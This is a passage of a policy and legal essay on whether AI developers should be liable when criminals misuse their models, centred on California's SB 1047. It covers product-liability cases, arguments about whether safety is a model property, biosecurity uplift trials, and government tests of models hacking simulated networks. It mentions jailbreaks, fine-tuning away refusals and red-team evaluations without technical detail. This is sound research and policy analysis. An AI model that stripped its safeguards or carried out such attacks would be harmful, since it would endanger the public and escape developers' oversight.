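Ball overstates the rule when he writes that a consumer had only to prove that a product had harmed him. The consumer also had to prove that the product was defective. In a note added later, Ball acknowledged that influential guidance for judges had moved design cases closer to negligence in 1998. His history is still a problem for the hammer comparison, because opponents of SB 1047 cited toolmakers as businesses that courts sensibly leave alone, while Ball complains that American courts make manufacturers pay far too often.

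Makers have to allow for some unintended uses of their products, but not all. In *Suchomajcz v. Hummel Chemical Company* (1975), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated the standard example that a chair maker can reasonably expect someone to stand on the chair. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* (1999), the same court cited a New Jersey ruling that a knife maker is not strictly liable to someone who cuts himself by using the knife as a toothpick. It also cited a case in which a bleach maker had no duty to warn people against carrying petrol in its empty bottles, because the list of such misuses would be endless. Under New Jersey law, a misuse is foreseeable if manufacturers could reasonably have anticipated it from the general experience of their industry. A remote possibility does not count, even if one manufacturer thought of it.

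### The rule for makers of parts

Ng's motor maker has a further defence because it sells a part. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 5 of its 1998 Restatement on product liability makes the seller of a part liable in two situations. The first is when the part itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The second is when the seller substantially participates in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration makes that product defective, and the defect causes the harm.

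This component-parts rule can protect even a maker that knows about the danger. The Third Circuit described a 1996 case, *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell*, in which hot water and carbon overflowed from a tank in a system for decaffeinating coffee beans and injured a worker who was trying to unclog the tank. The tank's maker knew from the designs that the tank would need safety devices once installed, but had not supplied them. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the maker owed the worker no duty regarding the dangers of the complete system.

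California's leading case is *O'Neil v. Crane*, which the state's supreme court decided in 2012. A former sailor died of a cancer caused by asbestos, and his family sued companies that made pumps and valves for his ship. The asbestos that harmed him came from insulation and replacement parts made by other firms. The court ruled that a manufacturer is liable for harm done by another company's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the two products. A manufacturer is not liable merely because it could have foreseen the danger.

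Ng's example fits these rules well. The motor in his guided bomb works properly, and the motor's maker did not help design the bomb. The component-parts rule does not settle whether an AI model is equally sound, or how much a developer contributes to an attack when its model supplies the plan.

### When a crime breaks the link

To hold a careless maker liable, a victim must also prove proximate cause, meaning that the carelessness was closely enough connected to the harm. Someone else's crime may break that connection, in which case lawyers call the crime a superseding cause. Whether it does usually depends on whether the maker should have foreseen the crime.

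Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts adds a qualification. If the defendant's conduct was careless because it was likely that someone would do a particular thing, the defendant can still be liable when someone does it, even if the act is a crime. Suppose a locksmith fits a front door with a lock that any key will open, and a burglar walks in. The locksmith could hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that burglary is illegal, since people buy locks to keep burglars out.

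Two Pennsylvania cases about stolen cars, both discussed in *Suchomajcz*, show that liability can depend on what the defendant should have foreseen. In one, a 14-year-old boy stole a car from a parking lot and hit someone with it. The state's supreme court let the victim sue the lot's owner because a jury might find that the owner should have expected an incompetent driver to steal the car. In a similar case five years later, the court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the victim had given no reason why the defendant should have expected the thief to drive badly.

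### The fertiliser bombs

The closest precedents for Ng's guided bomb example are cases about fertiliser. In February 1993, terrorists exploded a bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center, killing six people. They had allegedly made it by mixing two fertilisers, ammonium nitrate and urea, with other chemicals. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued three fertiliser manufacturers.

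The Port Authority had some strong facts on its side. It said that fertiliser had been used in a bombing at the University of Wisconsin more than twenty years earlier, and in attacks abroad since then. Samuel Porter had patented a way to stop ammonium nitrate from detonating by adding 5 to 10 percent of another fertiliser, at little extra cost. The process was meant partly to prevent bombings, and anyone could use it free of charge from 1985. Several European countries restricted explosive fertilisers. In the United States, according to the Port Authority, manufacturers had helped defeat state bills that would have required a safer formula.

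The trial judge nevertheless dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, and the Third Circuit agreed in 1999. At that stage the judges had to assume that all these allegations were true, so the manufacturers won even if they had ignored a cheap safeguard. The court reasoned that the pellets were raw materials, harmless until the terrorists altered them, and that the manufacturers had no control over the fertiliser after selling it. It also considered the bombing too remote a possibility for them to have foreseen, since the earlier attacks were scattered over decades, and held that the terrorists' crime was a superseding cause.

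The Port Authority had also argued that the manufacturers should have told their distributors to check that buyers had a lawful purpose. The court found no precedent for such a duty. It added that a warning to distributors would probably not have stopped terrorists who had gone to so much trouble.

The Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people, led to a similar case with worse facts for the manufacturer. According to Lexplug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, a case summary for law students, the victims alleged that ICI had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate labelled as the safer fertiliser grade. Someone using a false name bought 4,000 pounds of it from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. Another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of the claims in 1998. It reasoned that ICI could not have foreseen the bombing, because few terrorists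 had succeeded with ammonium nitrate and few people could carry out such a complicated crime. The court also held that the product was not defective, because the victims had not alleged that it was less safe than a farmer would expect.

Both decisions support the critics of SB 1047, but they rely partly on facts that can change. Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the outcome of the World Trade Center case but wrote separately that its value as a precedent rested largely on a "slender and temporal reed", the lack of foreseeability. He thought courts might eventually recognise new duties as attacks became more common and manufacturers kept ignoring available safeguards. The Oklahoma City bombing had already shown that the same kind of attack could happen again.

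Hoeveler's warning applies to only part of the court's reasoning. The judges considered New York law as well as New Jersey law, and concluded that in New York a manufacturer had no duty to prevent this kind of criminal alteration, even if it was foreseeable. They cited a case in which someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The manufacturer had no duty to use a form of the drug that was harder to tamper with, although a similar poisoning had happened four years earlier. Under this rule, a developer would have a good defence even if it knew that criminals were likely to alter its model.

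### The firecracker chemicals

Hummel Chemical Company also sold ingredients that were harmless by themselves, but it did not get the case against it dismissed. Its customer, a business run by Edwin Christie, sold firecracker-making kits by mail in defiance of federal injunctions. A boy named Gregory Kranyak ordered two of the kits, one after seeing an advertisement in *Popular Mechanics*. On July 4, 1970, he left a bottle containing some of the chemicals in a park in Chester, Pennsylvania. On July 6, someone dropped a match into the bottle, and the explosion killed two children and injured four.

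The trial judge ruled for Hummel because he thought the families wanted manufacturers to police everyone who bought their products. The Third Circuit reversed in *Suchomajcz*. The families alleged that Hummel knew, or should have known, that Christie was using its chemicals in illegal kits, and the court thought this made the case quite different from one about an ordinary seller. It weighed the danger of the sales against their social value, as negligence law requires. Children were likely to handle the kits and might be badly hurt, and selling chemicals for an illegal product had little or no value to society.

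Hummel argued that Kranyak had broken the chain of causation by leaving the chemicals in the park. The court answered that Hummel had a duty to warn because people were likely to misuse the chemicals, so it could not use a foreseeable misuse as an excuse. This is the rule in section 449, although the court applied it to a careless boy rather than a terrorist. The decision allowed a jury to decide whether Hummel had been careless, but did not itself find Hummel liable.

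*Suchomajcz* therefore limits how far the critics can rely on the fertiliser cases. A supplier of a harmless ingredient can be liable if it knows that a particular customer is using the ingredient to make something dangerous and illegal. The fertiliser makers knew only that terrorists somewhere had used products like theirs.

### The cockpit doors

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, victims and their families sued the airlines, airport security companies and Boeing, among others. Boeing had made the 757s that crashed into the Pentagon and a field near Shanksville, Pennsylvania. The plaintiffs said Boeing's cockpit doors were too easy for hijackers to open. In *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge in New York, Alvin Hellerstein, allowed most of the claims against Boeing to continue. He dismissed the strict liability claims over the Pentagon crash because Virginia does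 not allow strict liability in product cases.

Boeing relied on the fertiliser cases and argued that the hijackers' crimes were a superseding cause. Judge Hellerstein replied that the courts in those cases had found the bombings unforeseeable, whereas hijackers had seized aircraft many times. It was enough that Boeing could have foreseen a crash if intruders got into the cockpit, even if it could not have foreseen that they would fly a plane into the Pentagon. He called such a crash "the very risk that Boeing should reasonably have foreseen". Boeing also said that its cockpit doors had met federal aviation standards, but he was not persuaded that those standards defined everything the company owed to passengers and people on the ground.

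Hellerstein also distinguished the airlines and security companies from fertiliser makers, who had no control over who bought and altered their products. The airlines decided who boarded their planes and what passengers could carry. Since they screened passengers because of hijackers, a hijacking did not automatically release them from responsibility.

As in *Suchomajcz*, this decision was about whether the case could go ahead. Hellerstein did not find that Boeing's doors were defective or that the airlines had been careless. He also set limits in later cases. Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7* reported his ruling that United Airlines owed no duty to the plaintiffs over the collapse of a nearby building hit by debris from one of the towers.

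### Four cases side by side

In each case below, the attacker is responsible for his own crime. The table shows whether the maker might also have to pay.

| Case | Is the maker likely to be liable? | Main reason | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone commits an assault with a hammer | No | The hammer is well designed, and a harmless one would be useless | The seller knew what the buyer was planning |
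| Someone builds a motor into a guided bomb | No | The motor is a sound part, and its maker did not help design the bomb | The maker helped with the design or knew about the plan |
| Terrorists make a bomb from fertiliser | No, according to the 1998 and 1999 rulings | The fertiliser was harmless until they altered it, and the courts thought the attack unforeseeable | Repeated attacks, or knowledge of a particular buyer's plan |
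| Hijackers seize an aircraft through a weak cockpit door | Possibly | Keeping intruders out was part of the door's purpose, and a crash was foreseeable | Evidence that the design was reasonable or that a better door would not have helped |

The critics are right that the maker usually avoids liability. It probably does in three of the four cases, and in the fourth, Judge Hellerstein decided only that the victims could try to prove their claims against Boeing. But if manufacturers were exempt whenever a criminal misused their products, he would have had to dismiss those claims.

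Guns, which Hildenbrand mentioned alongside hammers, are the exception. New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that gunmakers owed shooting victims no general duty to be careful in how they marketed and distributed guns. It thought the connection between gunmakers and shootings was too remote, since a gun might pass through a distributor, a shop and several owners before a criminal used it. Congress went further in 2005 with a law barring most lawsuits against gunmakers over crimes committed with their products, a protection that AI developers lack and hammer makers have never needed.

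### What the same rules mean for AI developers

None of the cases in the table involved software or was decided under California law, so they are only a guide to how a court might treat an AI model. A developer's liability would depend heavily on how the attacker obtained the model and what he did with it.

A developer that sells access to its model for use in another firm's application has the strongest case for protection under the component-parts rule. It could lose that protection if the model itself was defective or if the developer worked closely with the other firm on the application's design.

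The fertiliser cases are harder to apply to the criminal who attacks a power grid with the help of a hosted chatbot. The terrorists had to turn the fertiliser into an explosive, whereas the chatbot might give the criminal precise instructions without anyone altering it. The developer could answer that instructions do no harm until someone chooses to follow them, and that the criminal's choice was a superseding cause. But developers train hosted models to refuse dangerous requests because they expect some users to make them. Those safeguards, like Boeing's cockpit door, are meant to stop deliberate wrongdoing. If a court found that the developer had been careless with them, section 449 would make it difficult to argue that the wrongdoing they were meant to stop had broken the chain of causation.

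The comparison with Boeing also has limits. Everyone knows that an aircraft will crash if the wrong person takes the controls, but people disagree about whether a model is dangerous in the same way. A victim would have to prove that the model made a real difference to the attack and that better safeguards would probably have prevented it. In the World Trade Center case, the Third Circuit doubted that warnings to distributors would have stopped determined terrorists, and a developer could similarly argue that better safeguards would not have stopped a skilled hacker.

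Developers of open-weight models could rely on different precedents. Someone who fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing requests is much like a factory that removes the safety guard from a machine. New York's highest court ruled in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) that the machine's maker was not responsible for such a change, however foreseeable it was. But New Jersey courts have held makers liable for alterations they could reasonably have foreseen. SB 1047 would have settled the matter by statute for the largest models by requiring developers to take reasonable care over many modified copies as well as the original.

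Control over who uses the product also matters. The developer of an open-weight model, like a fertiliser maker, cannot choose who uses it after release. The developer of a hosted model can close accounts, which puts it closer to an airline, although an airline searches a few hundred people before each flight and a popular chatbot has millions of users who can type whatever they like. If the developer's staff discovered that a particular customer was planning an attack and let him continue, the developer would be in much the same position as Hummel. Knowing that some unidentified customers will commit crimes is different, and *Suchomajcz* does not require a supplier to investigate everyone. How much developers can predict is a question of fact, and the answer may change as they gain experience.

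The fertiliser cases are weakest as an argument against passing a law like SB 1047. The Third Circuit declined to impose a new duty on manufacturers and wrote that it would "leave such an expansion of duty to the legislature". Courts are cautious about creating duties, partly because they see one dispute at a time. A legislature can hold hearings, restrict a duty to a few companies and specify the harms it covers. California's legislature tried to do this, and the standard it chose, reasonable care, is much closer to the tests in these cases than to automatic liability for misuse. Some supporters wanted automatic liability. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), for example, compared developing the largest models to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities.

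### A dangerous car or a search engine?

In Vox in 2024, Kelsey Piper asked whether an AI system was more like a car or a search engine. If a company released a car without testing it, and the car was far more dangerous than others and people died, the company would probably have to pay damages. A search engine company probably would not, even if a killer followed detailed instructions for mass murder from its top result. The main reason is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most claims over information provided by someone else.

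A chatbot has something in common with both. People ask it questions as they would a search engine, but it writes its own answers, so it is doubtful that the information comes from someone else, as Section 230 requires. Courts have also long been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court applying California law refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for what the book said. A developer could argue that a chatbot's instructions are more like the contents of a book than a faulty brake.

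Supporters of SB 1047 preferred to compare AI to cars. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wrote that cars, electrical appliances and houses all have to meet safety rules, and asked why AI should be treated differently (Bengio, 2024, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to place). These examples show that safety duties are normal for useful products, but they do not fully answer Ng, who agreed that regulators should inspect blenders but objected to regulating the motor. Aircraft, another of Bengio's examples, give a better answer, because the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft engines separately from the planes that use them.

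In his 2025 essay, Ball rejected the idea that AI is free from liability unless legislators intervene. Software companies have mostly avoided the lawsuits that other manufacturers face, but he expected AI to change that with or without state bills like SB 1047, and he saw this as a danger. He thought negligence would be a more lenient standard for AI than strict liability, but he was sceptical of any reform that promised a "race to the top" on safety, the same promise product liability reformers had made.

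An early test came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also applied the exception to the component-parts rule described above to an AI developer, letting Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its model into the app.

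The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The case also involved harm to a user rather than a crime against a stranger, so it did not test what happens when a criminal misuses a model. In August 2025, the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, made similar claims against OpenAI in a California court over his use of ChatGPT. OpenAI could not rely on the component-parts rule, because ChatGPT is its own application.

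If a court ruled that chatbots are not products, the strict liability rules for defective products would not apply, but a victim could still sue the developer for negligence, which also covers services and other conduct. SB 1047 would not have depended on whether chatbots are products, because it imposed its duty of care directly on the developer.

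## Can a model be dangerous before anyone builds an application with it?

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models before release, when most applications would not yet exist. Ng's objection that safety is a property of applications came from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued for it in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument is better than the motor analogy because it concerns requests that people actually make of language models like those behind ChatGPT.

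### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that phishing is a real danger. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails and used public information to tailor them to a particular person. A typical phishing email tells someone that a project deadline is close and asks her to click on a link, and an honest colleague might send the same words. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which might steal her password, and the criminal has no reason to show that page to the model. The model therefore lacks the one fact that separates the crime from ordinary office work, and training can't supply it. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be certain of never writing a phishing email, and honest people would have no use for such a model.

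The criminal in this example does not need a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but even a model that followed its rules perfectly would write the email. They made a similar point about disinformation. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. They cited research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

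In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use what it produces. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

On biological weapons, they wrote that information on creating pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts are obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the finished weapon. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask along the way are about synthetic biology in general, so a model could reliably avoid helping him only by refusing to help any bioengineer. This argument differs from the phishing one, which is about what information a model has access to, because it also relies on two facts that could change as models improve: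 how much a model adds to what is online, and how far it can help with the practical work.

### The exceptions, and what Ng left out

The essay's title is more sweeping than its text. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that safety depends "to a large extent" on context. This is closer to Ng's August article in TIME than to his unqualified statement in June. They also made exceptions for material that is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

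They originally listed nonconsensual sexual images as another exception, but corrected this in a footnote after a reader pointed out the mistake. A model cannot determine whether the person in a requested image has consented, just as it cannot determine what is behind the link in an email. But they added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nudes, because developers lose much less by refusing those than by refusing to write emails.

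If a developer can reasonably refuse a whole class of harmless requests to prevent some harmful ones, as in the footnote, then part of the argument about any other danger depends on how much lawful use the developer would have to give up to prevent it. Refusing detailed help with reconstructing a dangerous virus would inconvenience some virologists but very few other people. It would make a terrorist's task harder but wouldn't make the model safe, because he could still get help with general laboratory questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out.

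Ng also left out what Narayanan and Kapoor thought testing was good for. They thought red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm, could not settle whether people can misuse a model, because they always can. But it could give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. Their example was a model that could carry out a complicated attack from start to finish, by searching social media for a victim, writing the phishing email, taking over the account, stealing the data and covering its tracks. They wanted outsiders to run such tests, because a developer that discovered its model was good at hacking would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool, which gave it a reason not to test. SB 1047 would have weakened that reason, since a court could have held a failure to investigate the risks against the developer.

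The largest omission is Narayanan and Kapoor's closing argument that, morally, "developers should bear some of the societal costs of harmful uses of AI", because they profit from the beneficial ones. They thought the law had no way to enforce this, and called liability for misuse "extremely messy". They did not endorse SB 1047, and they considered thresholds such as 10^26 operations rather arbitrary. But they did not think AI developers were like the motor maker in Ng's analogy, who owes nothing for the guided bomb, even though Ng relied on their work.

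### Where should safety work happen?

In May, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought some of their points were important and others wrong. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the wider system or the place where people use it, and "blanket statements excluding one or the other are not helpful". Narayanan and Kapoor had written that aligning models was not useless, so the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. O'Keefe's criticism applies more strongly to Ng's June letter, which made the kind of blanket statement he objected to.

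Ng also conflates two claims when he uses the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that a well-behaved model is not enough to prevent misuse, but this does not mean that no property of a model can create a danger. For example, a cracked engine endangers any aircraft that carries it, even though a sound engine does not guarantee a safe flight.

Safety engineers have long faced the same question about physical parts. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call assessing a general-purpose model "upstream" safety and assessing a system in the setting where people will use it "downstream" safety. They favour considering context wherever possible. The same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where frail people may move unpredictably, and in a factory, where the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff.

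One of their examples is an actual electric motor. A car-industry standard lets engineers analyse a part separately from any particular vehicle, and one of the three researchers advised on doing this for a flat motor designed for electric cars. A manufacturer might put one motor on each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one real design. This supports Ng's view that it is difficult to judge a motor before anyone has built something with it, but the existence of a standard for doing so suggests that the industry still finds the analysis useful.

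McDermid and colleagues also point out that people can use a general-purpose model directly, without an application in between, for all sorts of tasks. In that case no downstream company will assess it, and the developer's own tests may be the only ones.

The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, whose signatories included Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, questioned the proposal to put all liability at the "application layer". If someone with no regard for the law uses a model to inflict massive damage, the letter asked, "what is the 'application'?" The signatories agreed that the criminal should be responsible, and that companies deploying AI in dangerous settings should be too. But they thought the costs should fall on those best placed to prevent the harm, who would sometimes include the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to the same principle when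 they discussed who should monitor for misuse.

The academics' question exposes the same gap in Ng's proposal as Ng's own guided-bomb example did, but it does not show that the model helped the criminal much. If the criminal could have done the same damage with a search engine, putting duties on the developer would achieve very little.

### Explosives, chainsaws and bazookas

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, replied to Ng's June letter by comparing AI with explosives. Explosives have good and bad uses, he wrote, and the law does not let people make whatever they like and sell it to anyone. It has rules on manufacturing, distribution, who may buy explosives, and reporting. These rules apply before anyone has decided how to use the explosives.

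Marcus went too far in accusing Ng of wanting "an absolute free pass for AI", since Ng supported rules for applications. His comparison shows that the law sometimes regulates a general-purpose technology directly, but it doesn't show that AI models are more like dynamite than motors. Even among chemicals, lawmakers treat a finished explosive differently from a fertiliser that a skilled person could turn into one.

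In an online discussion of the bill, a commenter asked whether a given AI product is more like a chainsaw or a bazooka. Shops can sell chainsaws even though they can kill. Ordinary people generally cannot buy working bazookas, because the risk that some buyers will use them to kill is too great, and nobody can build one that works only against bad people. The commenter thought evidence about each AI product had to settle the question, and that the bill offered a way to sort the products. Another commenter objected that a user could break a harmful plan into tasks that each looked innocent. The same problem arises with phishing, and it makes a dangerous model hard to fix, but it isn't evidence that the model is harmless.

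### A test for dangerous capabilities

A more exact test, based on the bazooka example, is that a capability is dangerous in any context if a malicious user needs little else to cause grave harm and could not easily have caused it without that capability. "Context" here means the application the model is used in and who deploys it. The state of the world still matters, since even a brilliant hacker could do little if all software were perfectly secure.

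A motor fails both parts of this test. Someone building a guided bomb also needs explosives, a guidance system, a casing, a way to launch it and the skill to assemble it, so the motor brings him only a little closer to having a bomb. If one manufacturer refused to sell to him, he could take a suitable motor out of something else. A hammer also fails, because although an attacker needs no other equipment, he cannot kill hundreds of people with it, and a rock or a length of pipe would work almost as well. A loaded bazooka passes because almost anyone can learn to fire it and few household objects can destroy an armoured vehicle.

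To be dangerous on its own, a model would have to provide most of what an attacker lacks. For a biological weapon, it would have to take the attacker from an intention to a working pathogen, including the laboratory work, much more reliably than books and websites do. For a cyberattack, it would have to find weaknesses in defended systems, write the code and carry out the attack, or guide an unskilled person through these steps.

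This test is stricter than SB 1047's. The bill's early definition of "hazardous capability" resembled the second part of this test, but it did not depend on what else the attacker would need. A model that helped a well-equipped group finish a weapon could therefore have fallen under the bill without being dangerous in every context.

The second part of the test concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what search engines, books and older tools already make possible. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the debate over open-weight models to focus on marginal risk, and they had worked with a large group of researchers on a method for assessing it that also accounts for existing defences. The group used this method to judge that open models added little risk in automatically finding software vulnerabilities but a substantial risk in producing non-consensual sexual images. It made both judgements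 by early 2024, and the one about software no longer seems accurate.

Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. Under SB 1047, the main comparison was with publicly available information, but developers may prefer to compare their model with a competitor's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by Beam's developer, Reflection. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, some using Beam and others using Kimi K3, a rival model already available. Reflection acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. But if each developer has to show only that its model is no more dangerous than the last one, every release could pass while the total danger grows. SB 1047 avoided part of this problem by leaving other covered models out of the comparison.

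### Biology: knowing and doing

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help inexperienced people with the practical work that Narayanan and Kapoor considered the hard part. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were switched off, so the trial mainly tested what the models could do rather than how well the classifiers worked.

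The tasks imitated reverse genetics, in which scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, not a pathogen. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

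Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

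The models' weaknesses help explain this. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice would struggle to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

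These results support Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025, access to a model was far from all a novice needed. More than nine in ten participants failed even though they had a laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain himself.

The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the full sequence of tasks. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis done after the trial, they combined the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help. They warned against treating the result as a worst case, because users and models were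 both likely to improve. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, near its end, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

Tests on computers have produced larger effects. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. The two results are compatible because a model can answer questions about a protocol without giving anyone the manual skill to carry it out. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, since they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The most dangerous user may therefore be someone Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded, a person with enough training to spot a wrong sequence but not enough to build a virus alone.

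Anthropic's assessments also distinguish between kinds of attacker. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, the company wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced attacker already has a laboratory, money and probably trained staff, so even a large benefit to such an attacker does not show that the model is dangerous whoever uses it. That benefit could still have mattered under SB 1047 if the attacker could not easily have finished the weapon without such a model. Anthropic was also judging its own product, an arrangement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrusted.

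Governments can also intervene in the physical work an attack requires. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends controlling steps such as DNA synthesis. If an attacker still has to order DNA, equipment and restricted materials, those controls can work even when a model's safeguards fail. This resembles Ng's argument because it places the defence where the harm happens. The defence becomes less reliable the more a model can help someone evade the controls or manage without the restricted materials.

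### Cyberattacks: a model that does the work

The evidence that a model can be dangerous before anyone builds an application with it is much stronger in computing than in biology, because a cyberattack needs no laboratory. An attacker with a computer, an internet connection and enough money to run the model may already have everything he needs except skill, and a model that can use a command line may be able to do the work for him.

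The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Some tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising longer attacks. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete.

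In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described Anthropic's new model as a step up from earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to take over the whole network in the cyber range, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

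By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. With only ten attempts each, a rise from three to six could be luck. More tellingly, the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts. SB 1047 covered attacks on critical infrastructure, which are closer to attacks on industrial systems than to the takeover of an office network.

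Completing a cyber range is the kind of early warning Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, since the model performs a long chain of steps that once required a skilled person. It also weakens their phishing argument, because a model that carries out a whole attack has nearly all the context that is missing when it writes a single email. The model might still lack information about whether the network's owner agreed to the attack, since a security company might hire someone to attack its own network in exactly the same way. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying such facts through checks on users, such as proof of the institution they work for, which is harder for an attacker to fake than a story in a request.

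AISI's April ranges had no active defenders or security monitoring, so they did not show that Mythos Preview could defeat a well-protected target. A real company might notice an intruder partway through an attack and disconnect them, and any failed attempt might alert someone. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that AISI was building harder tests with active defences. Until those results are available, the range scores are better evidence about poorly defended organisations, of which there are many, than about a well-run power company.

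*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities in real software, not just in a simulation. They spanned every major operating system and browser, and one had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic said the model had also turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Finding a flaw that experts have missed for decades is hard to explain as repeating what is online, so these findings bear directly on marginal risk.

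Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, records their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a good reason not to infer disaster from benchmark scores. But catastrophe may also have been avoided because safeguards worked, defenders kept up or capable criminals had not yet tried.

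In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Such a model comes close to passing the test, since the user has to provide little more than the goal. However, OpenAI made the designation itself, and a company may rate its model highly out of caution or to impress customers. No one has publicly shown that an unskilled person could use GPT-6 Astra to cause $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

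### The same skill in defenders' hands

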